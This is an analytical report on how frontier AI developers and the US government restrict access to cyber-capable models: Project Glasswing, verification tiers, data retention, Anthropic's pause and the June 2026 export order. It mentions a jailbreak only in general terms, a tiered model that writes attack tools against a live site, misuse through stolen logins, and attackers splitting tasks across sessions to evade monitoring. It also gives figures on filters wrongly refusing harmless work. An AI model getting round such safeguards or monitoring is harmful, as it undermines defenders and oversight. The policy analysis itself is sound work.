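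Some defenders have used the time well. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. British pilot schemes with frontier AI helped to find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. But finding flaws is now much faster than repairing them. By 22 May, about six weeks after the restricted release began, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75. At that pace, fixing the rest would take about nine more months. Anthropic expected the pace to pick up and suspected that it was missing some repairs. But some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked it to slow down its reports, and users are protected only once they install the repairs.

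The lead seems to last less than nine months. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in AISI's tests within weeks, and open-weight models follow some months behind. A head start of this length helps a browser company that can fix its own product in days much more than it helps a hospital with old equipment that nobody can update.

A short list of approved users also shuts out some defenders, who need much the same tools as attackers because both look for flaws in code. Approval lists tend to favour large companies, which already have good security staff. The NCSC judges that well-resourced organisations will gain most from defensive AI, while those with old technology and little money fall behind and become more attractive targets. Supporters of restriction can reply that the biggest software makers protect millions of small customers whenever they fix a widely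 used product. That is true of browsers and operating systems, but those fixes don't secure a small company's own badly configured network.

### The advantage argument

Someone who wants a model to give their country an advantage cares more about which country has it than about how customers use it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies should keep a lead over China. This argument holds only if the lead is large enough to bring real power, if it can last, and if it shrinks when Chinese developers get access to American models.

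Anthropic expects frontier models to find software flaws, coordinate drone swarms and automate surveillance that has so far needed human staff. It claims that a government could start using a new military capability within weeks. It also argues that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview before an American one did, the Chinese state would have been the first to get a tool that finds and combines software flaws on its own.

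Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI. He has studied how earlier technologies spread and found that electricity took decades to change armies, mainly through transport, communication and logistics. He also doubts that China would overtake the United States in putting AI to use, since Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at about half the American rate. If the effects take a decade or more to arrive, a lead of a few months matters much less.

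Ding's historical cases fit economies and armies better than hacking. A small team that already breaks into networks could use a better model immediately, without reorganising. Ding concedes that Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might let the state learn of them early, though he finds those rules unclear. The advantage argument is therefore strongest for spying and cyberattacks, and weaker for the broad military and economic gains that Anthropic also predicts.

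Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible by 2028. It bases this mainly on chips, citing an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic also expects the lead to reinforce itself, since better models help to build their successors. But a lead that comes from chips depends mostly on export controls on chips and chipmaking machines, not on which customers may use a finished model.

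Selling access matters mainly because it makes distillation possible. Anthropic says Chinese companies have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers in bulk. If this is an important reason those companies keep up, every widely sold model helps its competitors, and a harmless model helps them as much as a dangerous one. Vetting users for bad intentions would not solve this, because distillers can collect what they need with ordinary questions.

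A ban on foreign customers would not stop distillation either, if the distillers already use false identities. A provider would do better to look for unusual patterns and volumes of use. Ding also warns that a broadly worded campaign against distillation could hurt American researchers, who use the technique too. He questions whether a large American lead would make AI safer, as Anthropic hopes, and thinks tighter chip controls could undermine cooperation with China on safety.

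Anthropic wants Washington to promote exports of American AI rather than keep it at home, because a country also gains influence when others build on its technology. The advantage argument therefore partly conflicts with itself, since withholding a model protects the technology but gives customers to competitors. Rasser argues that the spread of American AI matters at least as much to the country's competitiveness as staying at the technical frontier, and that sudden cut-offs push foreign buyers towards cheaper Chinese models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a policy that weakens its Chinese competitors and promotes its own exports, though that does not make its argument wrong.

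### Secrecy and scrutiny

Both arguments give more power to whoever decides on access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this change "securitisation". When officials present an issue as a threat to the nation's survival, a smaller group makes the decisions, with less debate and disclosure than ordinary politics requires. The United States, for example, sets the threshold for government review of new models in secret. The European Union also lets officials examine models, but it sets out their powers in a published law, the AI Act.

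Secrecy causes practical problems as well as democratic ones. If nobody outside the government can see the criteria, a company that fails them cannot show that the government has made a mistake, and a competitor can exploit the system. Rasser describes how Amazon's chief executive passed findings from Amazon's researchers to the Treasury secretary, and how the government acted on them without publishing any independent check. Amazon sells its own AI models but is also a major investor in Anthropic. Even without assuming bad motives, Rasser concludes that such decisions should not depend on which executives can reach senior officials.

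Defenders of secrecy can answer that publishing a detailed threshold, or the flaw behind a decision, would show attackers where to look. This justifies keeping some of the evidence secret, but it doesn't justify hiding the rules and the general reasons for a decision, or denying a right to appeal. Rasser proposes that a permanent agency produce both classified and public assessments, and match its response to the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require only a fix and closer monitoring, while a serious one could lead to temporary limits. RUSI accepts that frontier models deserve some attention from security agencies and that there are reasonable arguments for different levels of access for different users. Its main complaint is that companies and governments choose those levels without common standards or a way to challenge them.

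### The GPS comparison

The United States has offered the public a weaker version of a security technology before. During the 1990s, the Defense Department deliberately added errors to the public signal from its Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites, a practice called Selective Availability. Civilian receivers were accurate only to about 100 metres, while military receivers with the right keys could remove the errors. The public signal was still accurate enough to find a harbour, but an enemy could not easily use it to aim a missile at a particular building.

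Selective Availability, the US policy of adding errors to civilian GPS signals, was losing its effect before it ended. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, the US military switched the errors off because it was short of military receivers and its soldiers were using civilian ones. Engineers also learned to put a receiver at a known location, measure the error there and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. By the late 1990s the US Coast Guard was broadcasting such corrections itself. President Clinton ended the policy in May 2000, after the military had shown that it could instead deny the signal in a particular region. Civilian accuracy improved roughly tenfold overnight.

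A public model with filters resembles the degraded signal, and a version for approved users resembles the military one. In both cases, clever users get around the limit, and honest users are hindered by it. The comparison also suggests that a government may relax a restriction when it can target the danger more narrowly, much as a provider might lift a filter once it can identify misuse by individual accounts.

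AI models are harder to restrict than satellite signals for several reasons. The military could reduce a signal's accuracy without affecting anything else, but a model's hacking ability is closely tied to its programming ability, so a filter that blocks one often interferes with the other. Developers can also train a rival model on another model's answers, whereas nobody could build a satellite from its signal. A competing satellite system took years and billions of dollars to launch, but a competing model may arrive within months. Finally, the models belong to private companies that need paying customers, whereas the government owned the satellites.

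Models are easier to control than GPS in one respect. GPS satellites broadcast to everyone and cannot identify who receives the signal, so the Defense Department could treat users differently only by giving keys to its own receivers. A company that hosts its own model can check its customers' identities and treat each of them differently.

### Proposals for a state-run project

Some people extend the advantage argument and want the state to build the best models itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI by about 2027 or 2028. He argued that start-ups could not protect it from Chinese spies. Later that year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds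 human abilities in all fields.

Security is the strongest part of this proposal. A state project could keep its weights in guarded facilities and vet its staff, and competitors could not distil a model that nobody sold. Atomic research also offers a precedent for keeping the science itself secret. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts that physicists began to withhold results voluntarily before the US government required it. One unpublished result showed that graphite worked well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had rejected graphite because they measured it wrongly, which may have delayed their work on a bomb.

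Mark and Scher stop short of proposing a state project. They want the government to license the release of models and classify sensitive AI research, both to prevent misuse and to stay ahead of rivals. But their test for release is that the government can assure the public that a model is "aligned and safe". A model could pass that test and still help a rival catch up, so the licence fits the argument about misuse better than the one about rivals.

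The comparison with the atomic bomb has limits. A bomb requires rare material and large factories, which a government can watch. AI also needs large data centres, but anyone who steals a finished model can copy it in hours. Companies fund AI research largely by selling access, whereas the bomb had no customers. Anthropic's revenue covered its $8.95 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026, but a state project that sold nothing would need taxes to cover such costs.

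Critics also worry about how other countries would respond. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would not accept an American project that aimed at lasting superiority. It might steal the model or sabotage the data centres, and the project would be too big to hide. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, thought that combining Western countries' efforts into a single project could either calm or worsen the race with China. They tentatively opposed the idea because it would put too much power in too few hands. Competing companies can expose one another's failures, and customers can test what they buy. A single secret project would have neither check unless Congress or the courts supplied one.

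A government can also gain influence without building anything. RUSI reports that President Trump and other officials have spoken favourably of the state taking stakes in AI companies, as it did with about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. Part-ownership would let the companies keep selling their models, but it would also give the government a financial interest in firms whose products it has to judge for safety.

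## Access levels that developers run themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI each decide who may use their strongest models for security work. In April 2026, Anthropic invited a short list of organisations to use Claude Mythos Preview, while OpenAI offered looser safeguards to anyone who could show who they were and why they needed them. By October, Anthropic was also taking applications, though it kept its most permissive access level for a small group.

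### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with twelve named members: Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. They could use Mythos Preview to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, to examine programs without their source code, and to test whether an attacker could break into their systems. Google and Amazon sell models that compete with Claude, but so many other people's machines run their software that excluding them would have defeated the project's purpose.

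Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. If about 50 organisations had shared the credits equally, each would have had $2 million, enough for a hundred searches as large as the one that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. Once the credits ran out, participants paid Mythos Preview's list price.

Anthropic had no plans to sell Claude Mythos to the public. It wanted to develop safeguards first and try them on a less dangerous Opus model. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, expected the caution to be justified, though he did not have access himself and noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz. Part of his evidence came from maintainers of Linux and of curl, a widely used program for transferring data,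 who had no stake in Anthropic's publicity. They had said that the AI-written bug reports they received had recently gone from mostly worthless to often good.

Other organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access while the company was still working on a formal programme for deciding who got in, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said it would next favour providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source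 software, and safety testers.

### One model under two names

A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners, the US government and approved biology researchers. It has kept this split in each version since. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different filters. When Fable 5 launched, its filters could block a question about hacking, biology or chemistry and send it to the older, weaker Opus 4.8 to answer instead.

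Most customers lose little from the safeguards, but security professionals lose far more. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of AI agents doing scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3, and Anthropic attributes the gap to the safeguards. SecurityWeek reports that even Opus 5, which had looser filters than Fable 5, would search source code for flaws but would not scan compiled programs, attack a network to test it, or write code that exploits a flaw.

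Security professionals who needed those abilities could apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. In July the program was free, had one level and covered only Opus and Sonnet models, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. In August the company let business customers on its Enterprise plan use Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced $35 million in credits for people securing open-source software. On 6 October the Cyber Verification Program opened to Mythos applicants, with three levels: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access, where Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new applicant.

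A separate scheme for biology, the Life Sciences Verification Program, gives vetted researchers access to Mythos 5.2's advanced biology abilities. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government. Approval for cybersecurity work changes only the cyber safeguards, so a laboratory that wanted help both studying a virus and securing its own network would have to apply twice.

### How a security firm gets access

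Suppose a firm employs eight penetration testers, who are paid to break into clients' networks and report how they did it. The firm wants Mythos 5.2 to write working attacks, so it needs Red Team Access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires an administrator to apply from an Enterprise or API account, because the cheaper Team plan qualifies only for Defense Access. The administrator shows photo identification, gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number, and may have to take a live selfie.

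The firm then has to prove that it does this kind of work. A recognised testing accreditation in its own name can be enough, as can a recent credit in the public register of software vulnerabilities for finding a flaw. Without either, the firm must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a recent client reference or a redacted report. A firm that good testers founded six months ago could easily fail. The firm also has to attest that it uses phishing-resistant logins, works on devices it controls and has checked its staff's backgrounds.

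Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but said in early December that high demand was slowing reviews. Applicants that qualify for Defense Access get it while they wait. After approval, the administrator sets up a separate workspace and adds only members of the team named in the application. Red Team Access allows up to 75 users, including all administrators. If a firm exceeds the limit, everyone in it loses access until the number comes down.

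The testers can now use the model on their own firm's systems. Using it for clients requires a second approval, which has a target turnaround of about a week. With that approval, staff may run the model for a client but may share only finished work they have reviewed, not the model's raw answers. The firm could not get permission to sell a scanner that clients prompt themselves, because Anthropic does not yet accept applications for such products.

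With both approvals, the testers can get exploits and imitations of real attackers for networks whose owners have agreed to the test. Anthropic still prohibits mass destruction of data, attacks that knock a service offline, physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also warns that approved users may get mistaken refusals. The testers' firm must let Anthropic keep its prompts and the model's answers so that automated systems can check them for misuse, and by default people can review what those systems flag.

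Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Using the model for clients without permission is also grounds for removal. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

Skilled and honest applicants can still be rejected. Under the October text of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company also considers the legal environment an organisation works in and the risks that someone could divert the abilities to another use or that a government could force the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A reputable contractor in an allied country could therefore be rejected because of its customers or its country's laws.

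### Trusted Access for Cyber

In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI added higher levels to Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme it had started earlier that year, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* quotes Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, as saying that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI still first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, its most permissive model at the time, to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

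OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) describes three access levels, with an example of each. A user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers harmless help instead, such as a program that checks whether a site runs an affected version. For a user with Trusted Access, the same model builds a deliberately vulnerable test server and an exploit that works on it. When the user then asks for an attack on a live website, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, the highest level, writes the tools to carry it out.

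OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. The example prompt gives a web address but no proof that the user has permission to attack the site. At this level, protection depends heavily on whom OpenAI lets in and how it monitors them. OpenAI requires stronger verification than it does for lower levels, and from June it required individuals to use an account protected against phishing.

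Trusted Access also governs who can use what in Daybreak, OpenAI's cyber security programme for businesses and security practitioners. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use, risk and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. No contract or purchase guarantees access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. Approved users may test systems they don't own with explicit permission, but they may not resell access, share it with customers or build it into a product. Our eight testers could therefore probably attack a client's network with the owner's consent, but they could not give the client the tool.

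The table compares the cyber schemes, including the public version of Anthropic's model. Prices are per million input and output tokens.

| Scheme | Who can get in | Scale | Price | What stays off limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April to October 2026 | Organisations that Anthropic chose | About 50, then about 200 organisations | Credits, then $25 and $125 | Work other than defence |
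| Fable 5.2 | Any paying customer | General availability | $8 and $40 | Risky cyber and biology requests |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Verified organisations and individuals on paid plans | No default limit on users | $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2 | Offensive testing and writing attack tools |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Testing firms and companies' own attack teams | Up to 75 users each | As above | Tests of critical infrastructure and the most dangerous techniques |
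| Anthropic Specialized Access | Teams authorised to attack systems such as power grids in tests | Up to 25 users each | As above | Uses banned at every level, such as extortion |
| OpenAI Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 | Verified individuals and organisations | Thousands of people and hundreds of teams planned | No separate price listed | Stealing passwords, spreading malware, attacking other people's systems |
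| OpenAI's Cyber models | Trusted Access users with extra approval | Limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber in May | $20 and $100 for the later GPT-6 Cyber | Work without the system owner's authorisation |

### Invitation or verification

The case for limiting a model to a short list of users is strongest when no other developer sells one with the same abilities. Anthropic could closely watch the 50 partners it allowed to use Mythos Preview. But within weeks OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview, to the public with safeguards. Anthropic's list could then no longer keep similar abilities from attackers, who could try to get round the safeguards on GPT-5.5. Defenders whom Anthropic had not chosen still couldn't use Mythos Preview.

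Verification can reach the small companies and volunteer maintainers that an invited list tends to miss. But handling thousands of applicants requires quick checks, which are better at establishing who people are than what they intend. Anthropic aims to approve Defense Access within two days, which suits a bug hunter with a deadline but leaves little time to investigate anyone. A criminal with a valid passport and a plausible job might pass. To reduce this risk, both companies limit what the easiest approval unlocks. At Anthropic, for example, an individual can never get more than Defense Access.

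By October the two schemes were much alike, with an ordinary model for everyone, looser filters for verified defenders and a further level for people whose job is to attack systems. Anthropic had changed its scheme more, partly because it had always aimed to widen access once it had better safeguards. The largest remaining difference in the companies' published terms is the US government's role in Specialized Access.

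### Refused researchers and misused accounts

Anthropic said Fable 5's filters sent a request to the weaker model in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. This figure covers all users, including people who never ask about hacking or viruses, so the share for a security researcher could be many times higher. It also counts both dangerous requests that the filters rightly stopped and innocent ones. Anthropic expected about 85 per cent fewer interventions on Opus 5. If that reduction applied evenly across sessions, the figure would fall below 1 per cent.

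Anthropic knowingly accepted some mistaken refusals. It launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter because a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It then spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules with expert advice to let harmless work through. Anthropic's head of product management for research told Axios that the company was being just as conservative with security work.

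Anthropic reported at the end of August that its cyber filters blocked 60 per cent fewer harmless requests with Fable 5.1. Part of the drop came from a rule change that let the public use Fable to find flaws, though not to write exploits for them. Outsiders don't know how many harmless requests the filters blocked before, so they cannot work out how often the filters still block them.

There is even less evidence about attackers misusing approved accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reported substantial evidence of attempted misuse of AI models in general, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some cases involved login details stolen from business customers. It gave no numbers and did not say whether any of the victims had special access. Stolen logins are a serious problem for verification because the person using the account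 is not the one the developer checked. This is probably why Anthropic asks approved organisations to use keys that expire within a week and logins that resist phishing.

### Customers who forbid data retention

An attacker can also split a job into harmless-looking pieces across many sessions and accounts. Anthropic argues that a developer has to keep records and compare them over time to catch this. From Fable 5 onwards, it therefore kept all prompts and answers for at least 30 days, even for business customers with agreements that it would keep nothing. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the company then deletes them automatically unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires otherwise.

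Banks, hospitals and law firms objected, since many of them work under rules about who may see their data, and even a trustworthy hospital could be unable to use the model. Less than three months after the launch, Anthropic changed course, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. It designed a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers, including Wells Fargo and other large banks. The customer stores the records in its own cloud account under its encryption keys, Anthropic's automated systems scan them, and any warnings go to the customer's staff. The system was not yet generally available in early December, but eligible customers could use Fable without retention until it was ready.

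In August, OpenAI announced its own safety system, which it was testing with early customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes how the system looks for misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined warning.

Anthropic's arrangement works well when the customer is the victim, because a bank wants to know if someone has stolen an employee's login. It protects less well against a customer who is the attacker, because the warnings go to the people who caused them. Filters still check each request as it arrives, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement. Because Anthropic also limits the system to eligible organisations, the remaining risk probably comes more from dishonest insiders than from anonymous criminals.

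### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. He did not set a date. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released three weeks earlier, stayed on sale. Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

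He announced two other delays at the same time. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people want). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company may wait longer if it has not made enough progress by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the company is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring work, and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continue.

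As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors with little human involvement. Research on safety, security and alignment can start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. The rule limits access for some of Anthropic's own researchers but does not affect customers.

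Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, called the essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. The group's model suggests that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid automation, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The training delay would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the two-to-three-day estimate is slightly too low.

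Amodei considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he saw no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice when that point has come. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China.

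Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot check the training delay, since only Anthropic knew the original date and decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had put off a training run by more than a month. Tech Trenches reads the November announcement as the same delay, presented as safety leadership after the company's shares began trading. But the October filing is also good evidence that the delay is real, as Tech Trenches accepts, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

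The public can check the pause on releases more easily, though only in part. Anyone can see whether Anthropic puts a new frontier model on general sale, but not whether it has one ready. The company has held back a model before. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying in October that Anthropic had kept Mythos from general release between February and June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The wait ended when Anthropic judged its own safeguards good enough to sell Fable 5.

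## The June 2026 export order and the law behind it

Anthropic alone decides when its November pause ends, but it did not control the restrictions that the US Commerce Department placed on two of its models in June 2026, three days after their release. The department relied on export-control law, which it had previously applied to AI mainly by blocking sales of advanced chips and had never used to control access to a model. No court ruled on whether the law gives it that power.

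### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on Tuesday 9 June. At 5.21 p.m. that Friday it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, quotes the letter as requiring a licence before Anthropic exported either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered the company's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain what made the models dangerous.

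In principle, Anthropic could have kept serving US citizens and permanent residents, whom export law does not count as foreign persons. But people open accounts with an email address and a registration form, which show neither citizenship nor immigration status, and the R Street Institute points out that a virtual private network easily disguises a user's location. Passports would not have identified every permitted user either, because many permanent residents carry foreign ones. A rough filter was also legally risky, since a wilful breach of the export act can bring up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer that evening. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

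The department was responding to the jailbreak that Amazon researchers had reported. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious it was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the flaw gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when the company refused. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. After two weeks of tests, it reported that several older and weaker models could produce the same results.

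*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another possible motive, based on a single source. Officials may have feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and could copy its abilities by distillation. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the order before a House committee. When a member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler replied, "It wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government had made its own assessment, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily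 strong. If so, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the order, though they may have reached that view only after the order was issued. The department has not published its assessment.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and daily talks followed. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) contains twelve questions that two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick on 18 June. They asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and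 who would decide.

Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign staff, and to its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. American organisations whose users were all citizens or permanent residents had never needed a licence, but Anthropic had cut them off along with everyone else, and it restored Mythos 5 only to organisations the government had approved.

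The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. It had been on sale for three days and then unavailable for about 18. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Lutnick publicly confirmed the decision.

Reuters saw the letter that ended the controls, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists what Anthropic had agreed to. It would look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Anthropic's own list adds that it will give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas that matter to national security,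 and to those models' safeguards. It will also give the government computing power for research and show it reports on attackers before publishing them.

The company also trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but stops more programming requests that are harmless. The order had named two models, but it ended with stricter filters for ordinary users and commitments about future models.

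### How export law reaches software

The Export Administration Regulations are the American export rules for civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. BIS enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Whether an exporter needs a licence normally depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. BIS publishes a coded list of controlled items so that companies can check for themselves. The two Anthropic models needed no licence before 12 June.

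BIS can also impose a requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once, without publication or public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Commerce Department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and has often followed them with public rules. A letter covering every foreigner in the world, however, was unprecedented.

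BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* counts the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, which the law calls a deemed export. If a laboratory in California shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on its staff, the law treats this as an export to India. Lutnick's letter used this rule to cover foreigners in the United States, including those who had helped build the models.

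The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. Section 744.22 of the regulations concerns military intelligence services in certain countries. Section 4817 of Title 50 of the United States Code concerns emerging technologies essential to national security.

Anthropic could in theory have applied for licences through an online portal. But under BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, officials review such applications with a "presumption of denial", so Anthropic would have had to persuade them to make an exception. It would also have had to tell them everything it knew about any military-intelligence use or user. The procedure is better suited to a company shipping one machine to one factory than to Anthropic, which said hundreds of millions of people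 could use its product.

### Whether answering a request is an export

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things the government might try to control, and the law fits some of them much better than others.

| What the government controls | Fit with export law | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Good, because they are the technology itself | Mainly foreign employees who handle them |
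| Dangerous answers | Arguable, because "technology" includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item | Foreigners who ask for such answers, for example about attack software |
| Any use of the running model | Weak | Every foreign user, whatever the question |

Lutnick's letter covered all use. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release mainly as a foreign person inspecting an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or someone passing on such material in speech or writing. A customer who asks Fable 5 to shorten an essay sees the shorter essay but nothing about the model's weights or design. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

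In advisory opinions on cloud computing in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also took the view that letting a foreign customer use software on a remote server is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Companies built international businesses on those opinions, which Mayer Brown notes were still on the bureau's website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The bill was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter. It suggests that many in Congress thought the bureau lacked this power, though legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that officials already have.

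The department's best argument is that someone who rents a model by the request can do nearly everything an owner of the weights can, apart from changing the model. A rule that covered only the weights would therefore let a hostile state use a model it isn't allowed to buy. The argument is stronger because customers can also use a rented model's outputs to train their own, a practice called distillation that Anthropic itself has complained about.

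The Harvard essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. Programmers write human-readable source code and convert it into object code, which computers run. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct much of the source code from the object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answers a release. This argument is stronger for foreigners inside the United States than for those abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an ordinary export, although a hosted model does not send its users object code.

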